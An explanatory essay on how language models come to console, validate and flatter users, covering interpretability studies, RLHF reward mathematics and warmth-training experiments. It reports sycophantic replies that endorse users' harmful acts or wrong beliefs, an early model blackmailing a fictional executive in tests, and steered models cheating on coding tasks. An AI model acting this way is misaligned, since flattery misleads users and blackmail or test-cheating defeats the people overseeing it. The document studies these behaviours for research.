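Lee, Lim and Choi (2022), in *Does GPT-3 Generate Empathetic Dialogues?*, gave such a prompt to davinci, a GPT-3 base model. The prompt introduced a conversation with an "empathetic AI assistant" who empathised well with human experiences and feelings. They then added the person's words from EmpatheticDialogues and let the model write the reply. They compared davinci with Blender, a much smaller dialogue model with 90 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned on the same collection. Three people recruited on campus judged 50 replies in each of two conditions.

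When GPT-3 saw only the latest message, the judges chose its reply as more empathetic in 46.7% of comparisons and Blender's in 32%, with the rest tied. On a four-point empathy scale, GPT-3 averaged 3.07 and Blender 2.78. When GPT-3 saw the whole conversation, the two won equally often, and GPT-3 averaged 2.85 to Blender's 2.79. The judges agreed only modestly (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26), so the 0.06-point difference means little.

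An automatic classifier ranked the models in the opposite order on emotional reactions, meaning expressions of warmth, compassion or concern. Blender scored 1.06 out of 2, against 0.81 for GPT-3 with one message and 0.64 with the whole conversation. Across the replies, however, a high score for emotional reaction did not mean that people found them empathetic. In an example from Lee and colleagues, someone said that deepening their connection to God was the most important thing in their life, and Blender replied "I'm sorry to hear that" before asking about the connection. The classifier gave Blender's reply the top score for emotional reaction and gave zero to a human's reply that it was a lovely thing.

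GPT-3 had no post-training and no ChatGPT-style replies in its corpus, but it could produce replies that people judged about as empathetic as those of a small model trained for the purpose. It did so because it was prompted to. Lee and colleagues did not test whether GPT-3 would console someone without being told to, which is closer to what users notice in a chatbot.

A year later, Qian, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation*, tested the same GPT-3 davinci model alongside GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, using one style of prompt for all three. This was close to the missing comparison, but they collected human ratings of empathy only for ChatGPT and several older systems. ChatGPT scored 4.64 out of 5, and the best of the older systems scored 3.89. They evaluated GPT-3 only with automatic measures of how closely its replies matched ones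 written by people. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 0.858 and ChatGPT 0.873 on a measure that compares words by meaning. GPT-3 scored higher, 2.22 to 1.86, on a measure that counts exact shared phrases. Neither measure shows which model was more empathetic, because a reply can be kind without resembling the one a person wrote. The models also weren't a matched pair, since OpenAI built GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT on a later base model.

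### Agreeing with the user

Researchers disagree about whether base models are sycophantic. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user, including the user's opinion on a question, and asked them to choose between two answers. Larger models agreed with the user more often. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and models with no RLHF already had a strong tendency to agree. Perez and colleagues found this worrying, but perhaps unsurprising because the internet contains many discussions among people who share a view.

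If that is right, sycophancy is largely a by-product of pretraining. In 2023, however, an independent researcher ran the test about language-processing research on OpenAI's models and got a very different result. The davinci base model agreed with the user 49% to 57% of the time, depending on the run and the exact prompt, where guessing would give 50%. The assistants text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 agreed more than 90% of the time. An earlier assistant, text-davinci-001, agreed only about 60% of the time, even though OpenAI used the same type of fine-tuning for it and text-davinci-002. The type of fine-tuning therefore cannot explain the whole difference, and the data probably matters too.

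People who tried to reconcile the two sets of results changed the ending of the prompt and the method of counting agreement, but this made little difference. Some also suspected that Anthropic's "pretrained" models had already been trained to respond as if they had been given a prompt of polite example conversations, but Perez said that they had not. The results may differ because the models were trained on different corpora. The disagreement is a good reason not to generalize about base models from one company's model.

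Chen, Ying and colleagues (September 2026) approached the question by examining the model's internals in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They used multiple-choice science questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong once the user writes, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". A user's wrong opinion could make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant from Meta, miss about a third of the questions it answered correctly on its own.

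Their main technique was patching. The researchers ran the model on a question without the user's opinion and stored its internal activity. They ran it again with the opinion, this time replacing one piece of the activity with the stored version. If the correct answer came back, that piece had been carrying the user's influence. They measured the effect as

(Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

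where Δ is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the user's answer. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference.

At around layer 12 of Llama's 32 layers, the opinion began to influence the position where the model would write its answer. The model did not retrieve an answer until layer 17. Chen and colleagues then patched individual attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another, and found a small group of early heads that carried the opinion. Patching the four strongest reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5% of the selected questions.

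The model relied on mostly the same attention heads when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", it relied largely on different heads, several of which seemed to suppress the correct answer. Two prompts that both produce sycophantic agreement can therefore work through different parts of the same model, and consoling someone may involve other parts still.

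Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama's base model to see whether post-training had created the mechanism. They had to change the wording because "I believe the answer is (B)" only expresses a user's opinion if the model has learned who "I" refers to in a chat. They instead inserted the statement "The answer is (B)" and used the same phrasing for the assistant.

| | Early heads, which carry the stated answer | Late heads, which retrieve an answer |
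|---|---|---|
| Shared among the ten strongest in each model | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects between the two models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base model | 0.051 | about 0.12 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, assistant | 0.116 | about 0.12 |

The early heads already had this effect in the base model. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest and left the late heads almost unchanged. The doubling needs a small correction because Chen and colleagues chose the ten early heads for their strength in the assistant and then looked up the same heads in the base model, which tends to exaggerate the increase. But their figures for all the early heads also point to an increase. A regression of the assistant's effects on the base model's has a slope of 1.33, and dividing this by the correlation of 0.68 shows that the effects were about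 twice as spread out in the assistant. For late heads, the same calculation gives a ratio of roughly 1.05.

The comparison covers one model with 8 billion parameters. It also doesn't show how often a wrong statement sways the base model, because the researchers kept only questions where such a statement swayed the model. It makes sense for a base model to follow a plain statement in its text, since documents are usually consistent. The behavior that post-training amplified in Llama may have started as ordinary attention to context and become deference once the text came from a user with an opinion. Similarly, pretraining could supply the ability to respond to distress with comfort, and post-training could make the model do so far more readily, but nobody has traced the heads involved in a consoling reply in this way.

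### Emotion vectors in Claude and Llama

Anthropic's April 2026 post *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* describes a search for internal representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories in which characters experienced each one. They then fed the stories back through the model, recorded its activations and extracted the pattern characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

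A vector found this way might only detect emotional vocabulary. To check, the researchers wrote sets of prompts that differed only in a number. In one set, a user says they have taken a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice. As the dose rose towards a lethal level, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the reply and the "calm" vector became less active.

In one example from Anthropic's researchers, a user wrote "Everything is just terrible right now", and the "loving" vector became active before Claude's empathetic reply and stayed active during it. The user has expressed misery, and someone consoling them might feel love, so the vector fits the character about to speak better than it fits the user. The researchers found that the vectors mostly encode the emotion relevant to the current or coming text, and do not keep a running record of Claude's state. They say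 that none of this shows that the model feels anything.

A vector can be active without causing the behaviour it accompanies. Anthropic's researchers used steering to test for causation in other behaviours. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed a fictional executive in 22% of test runs, and adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate while adding "calm" lowered it. For "loving", the post gives only an example of activation. A matching experiment would be to subtract that vector while Claude answers the unhappy user and check whether the reply is still sympathetic.

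Even then, the model's wording did not always reflect the active vector. In coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly, adding the "desperate" vector made it cheat more, sometimes in calm, methodical prose with no sign of emotion. Warm wording may be an equally unreliable sign of which vectors are active.

Anthropic reports that the model inherits its emotion vectors from pretraining and that post-training shapes how they activate. Chen and colleagues found much the same division for sycophantic agreement. In Sonnet 4.5, post-training increased the activation of emotions such as "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and reduced that of intense ones such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". This is nearly the opposite of what would be expected if assistant training simply made a neutral model cheerful. A subdued manner may suit a grieving user better than an enthusiastic one, but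 Anthropic's examples include no figure for "loving", so it remains unclear whether post-training made Claude more affectionate towards unhappy people. Anthropic also describes the pretraining text as "largely written by humans", so some of what the model inherited could have come from other chatbots.

Outsiders cannot repeat this work on Claude, because Anthropic does not release the model's parameters. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, tried it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead, with Anthropic's own coding assistant writing the software. Llama wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of the 171 emotions, 205,200 in all. For each emotion e the vector was essentially

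v_e = (average activation over stories about e) − (average activation over all stories)

after removing patterns that also appeared in neutral text. Hong then gave Llama 12 short scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, such as "My dog passed away" for sadness. The intended emotion's vector matched best in nine of them. Numbers worked too, with 19 of 24 trends running in the expected direction as a dose or some other quantity changed.

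Steering worked less well. Hong added emotion vectors while Llama chose between pairs of activities, expecting pleasant emotions to make the steered activities more attractive and unpleasant emotions to make them less attractive. Only 3 of 35 vectors moved the average preference in the expected direction. Hong attributes this to pleasant emotions making Llama reject the harmful activities on the list so strongly that the average fell. An earlier trial with fewer kinds of activity had given the expected result, which lends the explanation some support. The shifts were also small, at most about 5 points, while Llama's ratings spanned nearly 700. Hong reports nine of eleven criteria as met in the text and ten in the summary table, but marks the direction of steering as a failure in both.

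Hong's reproduction makes it more likely that emotion vectors are common in language models and not peculiar to Claude. It provides no evidence on whether they come from pretraining, because Hong used only the instruction-tuned Llama. For open models, the probing of base models in *Whether, Not Which* is still better evidence on that question. Meta has also published Llama's base model, so anyone could extract the "loving" vector from it and check whether the same direction becomes active when the assistant answers someone in distress.

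## What human preferences reward

Comparisons of base models with assistants show that post-training changes how models respond to users, but they don't show how much of the change comes from annotators' preferences. Those preferences are a plausible cause of kinder responses, because most people like to be comforted.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) imagines two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one begins "You'll be fine" and tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one says that the situation sounds stressful and the reaction is normal, then suggests a single practice run. Lambert thinks RLHF is best understood as shaping style in this way, and credits it with the warm, engaging answers that users now expect. An annotator who prefers warmth is not necessarily choosing reassurance,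 since the warm reply mostly acknowledges the feeling, while the blunt one promises a good outcome.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers need to turn thousands of such choices into a number that training can increase. The standard method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every reply has a hidden score r and the chance that a judge prefers reply i to reply j depends on the gap between their scores:

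P(i preferred to j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Two replies with equal scores are each preferred half the time. As Lambert points out, adding the same amount to every score does not change these probabilities. A high score therefore means only that a reply is preferred to the others, and all the replies could be bad.

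The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, the training loss is −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the model gives the rejected reply a higher score.

Suppose, in an invented example, that annotators compare pairs of replies that differ only in their first sentence. One opens with "That sounds crushing, and it makes sense that you're upset", and the other goes straight to the advice. Annotators choose the validating opening 60% of the time. If Δ is the gap between the two scores, the average penalty is

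−0.6 ln σ(Δ) − 0.4 ln σ(−Δ)

which is smallest when σ(Δ) = 0.6. That gives Δ = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The reward model has learned to give validating openings an extra 0.41.

### From a score to behaviour

When developers train the LLM towards high-scoring replies, they commonly keep its language coherent by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The quantity to maximise is

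average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ old model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's replies. It is zero if the models behave identically and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of changing. For a prompt x and a reply y, the best possible new model is

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective. For any candidate model π, the objective becomes β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_new). Nothing about π affects the first term, and the second is never above zero, so the best choice is to make the divergence zero by setting π equal to π_new.

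Z(x) cancels when two kinds of reply to the same prompt are compared, so training multiplies the odds of a validating opening by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward advantage of such an opening and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the model used validating openings 30% of the time before RLHF. With Δ = ln 1.5 and β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58, from 3 to 7 to roughly 25 to 1, and the model uses these openings 96% of the time. With β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of only 1.5, and the share rises to 39%.

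| Annotators preferring the validating opening | Reward gap | Share after training, β = 1 | Share after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 32% | 49% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 34% | 76% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 39% | 96% |

Training selects for validation in this example even though nobody specified it, and a mild preference among annotators is enough. The engineer who chose β might have been thinking only about keeping the text fluent. If the model had started at 50% and β were 1, it would have ended at 60%, matching the annotators' preference exactly. A smaller β exaggerates that preference.

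The example assumes that the reward model learns the gap exactly, that training reaches the optimum, and that the score doesn't depend on anything else that changes with the opening, such as length. Real training usually stops before the optimum. The values of β are meaningful only for rewards on this scale, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

The basic preference model makes a less obvious assumption, which a statistical survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns about. It treats all annotators as having the same underlying preferences, although they differ in expertise, attention and values. In the example, 60% could mean that every annotator leans slightly towards validation, or that six in ten always want it and four in ten never do. The reward model learns the same reward gap of 0.41 in both cases. In the second case, at β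 = 0.1, four in ten annotators get an assistant that nearly always opens with validation they don't want.

The 60% might also be an average over different kinds of message. For example, annotators might prefer a validating opening 80% of the time when the user is upset and 40% of the time when the user has a question about a spreadsheet. At β = 0.1, a reward model that distinguishes the two cases would push validation close to 100% for the upset users and below 1% for the others. A reward model that can't distinguish them would lead the assistant to validate both groups. An assistant that validates everybody may therefore reflect a crude reward model as much as annotators' preferences.

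### What the comparisons contain

Whether real preference data resemble the example is an empirical question. The early study usually cited is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the studies that found people prefer sycophantic models to other models.

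*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that doesn't require researchers to choose a trait to look for in advance. It analyzes seven preference datasets with sparse autoencoders, networks that break complicated data into separate features, many of which people can interpret. In each analysis, the paper reports a small number of interpretable features that matter for what annotators chose.

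The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express, which is important for validation. If both replies in nearly every pair open with sympathy, perhaps because the same polite model wrote them, annotators cannot choose for or against it. Their choices would then produce a gap near zero even if they cared about sympathy very much, and a developer who looked only at those choices could wrongly conclude that they were indifferent.

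Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. The users presumably wanted answers and weren't trying to make models toxic, but a model trained on their votes would still have learned some toxicity. Similarly, a model might learn to give false comfort from annotators who only wanted a pleasant reply.

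*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that preference data also favours long answers, which look more helpful, and fluent but wrong answers. It adds that judgements vary with annotators' instructions, culture, expertise and tiredness, and even with the layout of the screen. The bias towards long answers could favour sympathy, because a sympathetic sentence makes a reply longer.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether annotators' answers are preferences at all. It draws on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or made up a preference on the spot from available cues. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

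The inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found was biased in particular directions, which makes it worse than random noise. Random choices would move the 60% in the example towards 50% and weaken the training. But suppose that four choices in five are random and the fifth always goes to the reply with the kinder first line, because the annotator read no further. The validating opening again wins 60% of the time, and training at β = 0.1 again raises that to 96%. The preference data would look the same if annotators had considered both replies and wanted sympathy.

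### Endorsement is popular

Most early work on sycophancy tested whether models agree with explicit claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France". ELEPHANT, a 2025 study led by Myra Cheng of Stanford University, looked at social sycophancy instead. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite it for chatbots affirming users against social consensus. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) defines social sycophancy as general affirmation of the user, including their actions, perspectives and self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", the model both contradicts and flatters the user.

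Cheng and colleagues first gave 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, a total of 11,587 prompts. Another language model judged whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. Two thousand of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all of these, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

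The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the human baseline on the Reddit posts was zero and no rate can be 49% higher than zero in relative terms. On general advice questions the baseline was 39%. The rates also leave out replies that took no explicit position. For the median model, the figure for advice rests on 885 of 3,027 questions, so models that seem to endorse nearly everything often endorsed nothing in particular. (The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gave 50% and two experiments with 1,604 participants. The journal version has three, with 2,405.)

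The three experiments tested how people respond to such replies. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people would judge them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the majority. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

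Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. Those who read them trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again, by 13% in the live chats. But after live chats with the sycophantic model, people felt 25% more in the right than those who had used the non-sycophantic model, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from content in one experiment. Some participants read replies in a warm, human-like style and others read neutral, machine-like ones. Tone had no significant effect of its own on ratings of quality or on the intention to return. People rewarded being told that they had acted well, about as much in a flat voice as in a friendly one. This complicates explanations of where chatbots' kindness comes from, because it suggests that annotators' preferences could select strongly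 for endorsement and only weakly for warmth.

Every reply in these experiments either endorsed the participant or disapproved. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Participants may therefore have rated endorsing replies higher simply because they disliked criticism. A reward model would learn the same difference in ratings whether people disliked criticism or liked praise, but a developer trying to fix the problem would want to know the cause, since more tactful disagreement might solve only the first.

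### A template for empathy

Gueorguieva and colleagues defined ten tactics that a reader can identify in supportive replies, including validation, paraphrasing, advice, questions and self-disclosure. Three models and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field answered 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. A separate group of 500 participants then rated the replies for empathy without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71 out of 5, and the models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20.

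Both models scored higher than the people despite writing less, so length doesn't explain the gap. Llama 3.1 averaged 147 words and Qwen 2.5 averaged 166, while the people averaged 234. The result is common. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite two reviews, in which 19 of 19 effect sizes and 13 of 15 studies favoured AI. People rate a reply as less empathetic when told that an AI wrote it, but an annotator comparing two model replies would presumably mark both down equally.

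The models followed much the same sequence. A reply might begin with "sorry", then paraphrase the problem and validate the feeling, sometimes with a word of encouragement. After that it alternates between advice or information and further paraphrase, occasionally returning to validation. The researchers wrote this sequence as a regular expression, a formula for matching patterns in text, and counted how many replies fitted it. They developed it on the first set of replies, then tested it on newer models' replies to 1,000 other posts.

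| Writers | Replies fitting the template |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | 83%, 85%, 90% |
| People with a psychology background | 40% |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 | 69%, 83%, 60% |
| Authors of top-rated Reddit comments | 6% |

When a model's reply fit the template, the template covered 81% to 92% of it. Human replies varied much more. The Reddit commenters talked about their own experience in 68% of replies, while the first three models never did. Those models also rarely asked questions, even though questions help a listener understand another person's trouble.

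The coding scheme doesn't separate empathic language from reassurance. "Validation" includes "You're not overreacting", which could be false, and "reappraisal" includes "everything will be okay". The high rates of validation, 90% or more in the first three models, therefore show that models address the feeling, but not how often they make promises about the outcome.

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the models are popular because they have learned a well-liked template. That may be right, but participants rated whole replies, and the researchers say they did not set out to find the most effective template. Testing the idea would require putting the same reply in a different order and having people rate both versions. The Reddit comments are a reason for some caution, because they were the top-rated ones of at least 100 words and looked almost nothing like the template. Readers could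 choose only among the comments people had written, so this doesn't prove they would have disliked the template, but it does suggest that a model trained on forum votes could have quite a different manner from one trained on paid raters' scores.

### How much warmth people want

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that raters always prefer more warmth. If they did, RLHF would keep adding it. The researchers instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of two traits at once: warmth and competence for 58 participants, and cognitive and affective empathy for another 57. Each participant had 18 exchanges with the chatbot (over 2,000 in all) about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated it on seven-point scales after every second exchange.

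| Change in rating, minimal to maximal | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +1.3 | No significant effect |
| Trust | +0.6 | +2.3 |
| Usefulness | +0.5 | +3.0 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence did far more than warmth to make it trusted and useful. Almost all the gains from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels, with no significant difference in trust or human-likeness between medium and maximal. Cognitive empathy raised trust by about half a point and also levelled off at medium, while affective empathy had no detectable effect on trust.

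This may explain why tone mattered so little to Cheng and colleagues' participants. The study compared neutral and warm tones, and people may mainly object to a cold one. It also fits the finding in *What Makes an LLM Response Read as Empathic?* that human raters did not reliably prefer models trained to use more emotional reflection. Those models were already assistants, so they may have been past the point where more reflection would please anyone.

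However, a model may keep getting warmer past the point where ratings level off. If most comparisons set a cold reply against a moderately warm one, the reward model may learn that warmer is always better, and training would then make the LLM warmer than any reply the annotators judged. Lambert calls the general problem over-optimisation, which arises because the reward is at best a proxy for what people want. Collecting comparisons between moderately and maximally warm replies would correct it.

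Kadambi and colleagues measured trust and usefulness rather than choices between replies, and their participants were 21 on average. They report in the abstract that personal topics amplified the effects, but in the main analysis topic explained little, and no difference between individual topics remained significant after statistical correction. The study is not enough to support the claim that people want more warmth when discussing relationships.

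### Liking is not yet a cause

Cheng and colleagues write that training on user satisfaction has "likely already shifted" models towards appeasement. The inference is reasonable, but they didn't train a model to test it. People like many things about chatbots that don't come from RLHF, such as correct spelling, which a base model can learn from its corpus.

Annotators' taste can explain why LLMs validate users only if the comparisons include pairs that differ in validation, annotators favour the validating reply, the reward model learns this preference, and RLHF then increases validation more than it would have without that preference. The studies of users provide only indirect evidence for the second condition, because an annotator often judges a reply to somebody else's problem and gains nothing from seeing a stranger praised. Cheng and colleagues' vignettes reduce this concern slightly,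 since people who only imagined being in the dispute still rated endorsement higher, though they did so while taking the user's side. When a company trains on ratings from its own users, as OpenAI did for the sycophantic ChatGPT update it withdrew in 2025, the people judging the replies are the ones being flattered.

The template study can be read either way. Pretraining alone seems unlikely to produce such uniform replies if only 6% of typical forum comments fit the template. But the researchers instructed the models to act as a "peer supporter" and to be empathic, and such a prompt might favour characters who write like people with psychology degrees, whose replies fitted the template 40% of the time. (The study could not rule out that some of these people used an LLM.) An increase from 40% to the models' rate of 83–90% multiplies the odds of a template reply by roughly 7 to 13. By the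 formula for the optimum with β = 0.1, annotators would need to prefer template replies only 55% or 56% of the time to produce that increase.

Selection by human preference could plausibly have produced the template, but so could example replies in supervised fine-tuning or a developer's written request for supportive answers. Gueorguieva and colleagues found a similar template across three model families and take this as a sign that differences in training had little effect on it. Similar annotators at each company would also produce that pattern, as would companies learning from one another's chatbots.

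An experiment could settle the matter by changing only the preferences. A developer would take a set of comparisons, find the pairs where a reply won because it was more validating, and reverse those labels in one copy of the data. Training the same starting model on each copy would then show how much validation the preference had added. Movva and colleagues' relabelling of harmful examples had a similar design and a large effect. In a related experiment, researchers trained models directly to be warmer and found that they became more sycophantic. This shows that training can link the two traits, but not that ordinary annotators' choices did so.

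### When annotators have instructions

The invented annotators had almost no guidance, but real annotators often work from written guidelines, which can change both how strong a preference is and where it comes from.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, measured how guidance for annotators affects the resulting model. In one condition, annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies. In another, they also saw notes on the task, including the qualities a good reply should have and guidelines for judging it. The notes improved the reward model's score by 1.1 points, a larger gain than the bare comparisons produced. A full protocol that added search engines and other LLMs improved it by 3.2 points. The same annotators worked in all conditions, on sets of data that had given nearly equal results beforehand. The scores measure a reward model's general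 quality, not warmth specifically, but they show that what annotators read before judging affects what the model learns.

In the invented example, suppose the developer adds "prefer replies that acknowledge the user's feelings" to the guidelines, and annotators choose the validating opening 80% of the time instead of 60%. The reward gap rises from ln 1.5 to ln 4. At β = 1, training now raises the share of validating replies from 30% to 63%, instead of to 39%. The algorithm and annotators are the same, but validation is now a specified behaviour because the developer named it.

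Guidelines that ask for a "friendly" or "helpful" reply fall somewhere between by-product and design. An annotator may reasonably read "helpful" as including a kind word, whether or not the developer meant that. Asking for friendliness specifies a tone, but it hardly specifies telling users that they were right to paste in a signature. If such endorsement spreads because annotators find it friendly, it results from their ratings, even though the developer specified the friendly tone. Guidelines can also limit reassurance, for example by telling annotators to mark down flattery or any promise that the reply can't support.

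Testing the trained model won't show which of these happened. At β = 0.1, a preference of 60% without guidelines already produces validation 96% of the time, and a guideline requiring validation would produce much the same behaviour. To tell the difference, outsiders would need the guidelines and the annotators' choices before and after receiving them. Even then, it may be hard to tell whose preference a guideline reflects. In the Skywork experiment, a language model wrote the notes on what a good reply should contain. If a model like that recommends acknowledging feelings because earlier annotators rewarded it for doing so, the resulting guideline states a preference those annotators had left unspoken.

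## Experiments that train warmth in or out

Outsiders rarely see a company's annotation guidelines, but they can train a model to adopt a particular manner and measure what else changes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this with warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April. Other researchers have rewarded models for making simulated people feel better, or trained small models to copy the sympathetic replies of large ones.

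### Warmer versions of the same answers

Ibrahim and colleagues started with five models already trained as assistants: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-4o. For training data, they used ChatGPT conversations that users had donated to a public collection, sampling equally from factual questions, creative requests, technical help, advice, refusals and everything else. This gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to be warmer, with expressions of empathy, validating language, inclusive pronouns and a more informal tone, and instructed it to preserve the exact meaning, content and factual accuracy.

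Supervised fine-tuning on these rewrites made all five models warmer. Most of the increase came in the first two passes through the data, and the researchers tested the models as they were after the second pass. They measured warmth by comparing the probability that GPT-2, a small, old language model, assigned to a reply after words like "My friend said" and after words like "The stranger said". Human raters also judged the fine-tuned models' replies warmer than the originals'.

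The researchers checked 50 of the rewrites against the original replies. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6% of the full set could contain a changed fact, because the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/n after n checks that find no errors. A larger check would have been useful, since a rewrite that dropped a correction to spare someone's feelings would directly train the model to be inaccurate.

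### More errors, especially for sad users

Both versions of each model answered 500 questions from each of three tests: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as a user asking about a relative). They also answered 125 prompts that tested whether they would promote conspiracy theories. Each question came in 18 forms, with or without a remark about the user's feelings or situation, and with or without a wrong belief. The analysis covers 439,792 responses. GPT-4o marked the answers on these four tasks, and the researchers compared its marks with human judgements on a sample of 235.

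The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy prompts and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise, after adjusting for differences between models and tasks, was 7.43 points. Relative to the original error rate on each task, the average increase was 60.3%. For example, an error rate that goes from 10% to 16% has risen by six percentage points, or by 60%. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is above the average for each of the four tasks, so that range can only describe particular models or conditions.

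The adjusted average comes from a logistic regression in which warmth training has a coefficient of 0.4266, meaning that it multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by e^0.4266, or about 1.53. An error rate of 20% would rise to about 28%, and one of 5% would rise to about 7.5%.

Remarks about the user changed the size of the gap between each warm model and its original.

| Remark added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
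|---|---|
| None | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| The user's relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |

Sadness accounted for most of the effect of emotion, since anger and happiness made no significant difference. Sad users are also the most likely to want comfort. The warm model would be more likely to give a wrong answer about retake rules to a student upset about a failed exam than to someone who asked the same question cheerfully.

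The researchers tested sycophancy by adding a user's wrong belief to the question. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model's reply is that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat. Across the tests, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. With neither, the gap in this analysis was 6.8 points. Roughly four of the 11 points therefore seem to come from deferring to the user, and the rest from mistakes the warm models would have made anyway.

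### Cold training and warm prompts

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to its tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models standard tests of broad knowledge and arithmetic reasoning. The warm versions did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only these tests would have found little wrong with most of the warm models.

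Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter replies tended to contain more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth training only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most informative control was cold training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and condition, error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original model's to 13 points lower. Cold models made fewer errors than warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. For the preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), they had cold-trained only Qwen and Llama. The *Nature* version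 added GPT-4o, a large commercial model.

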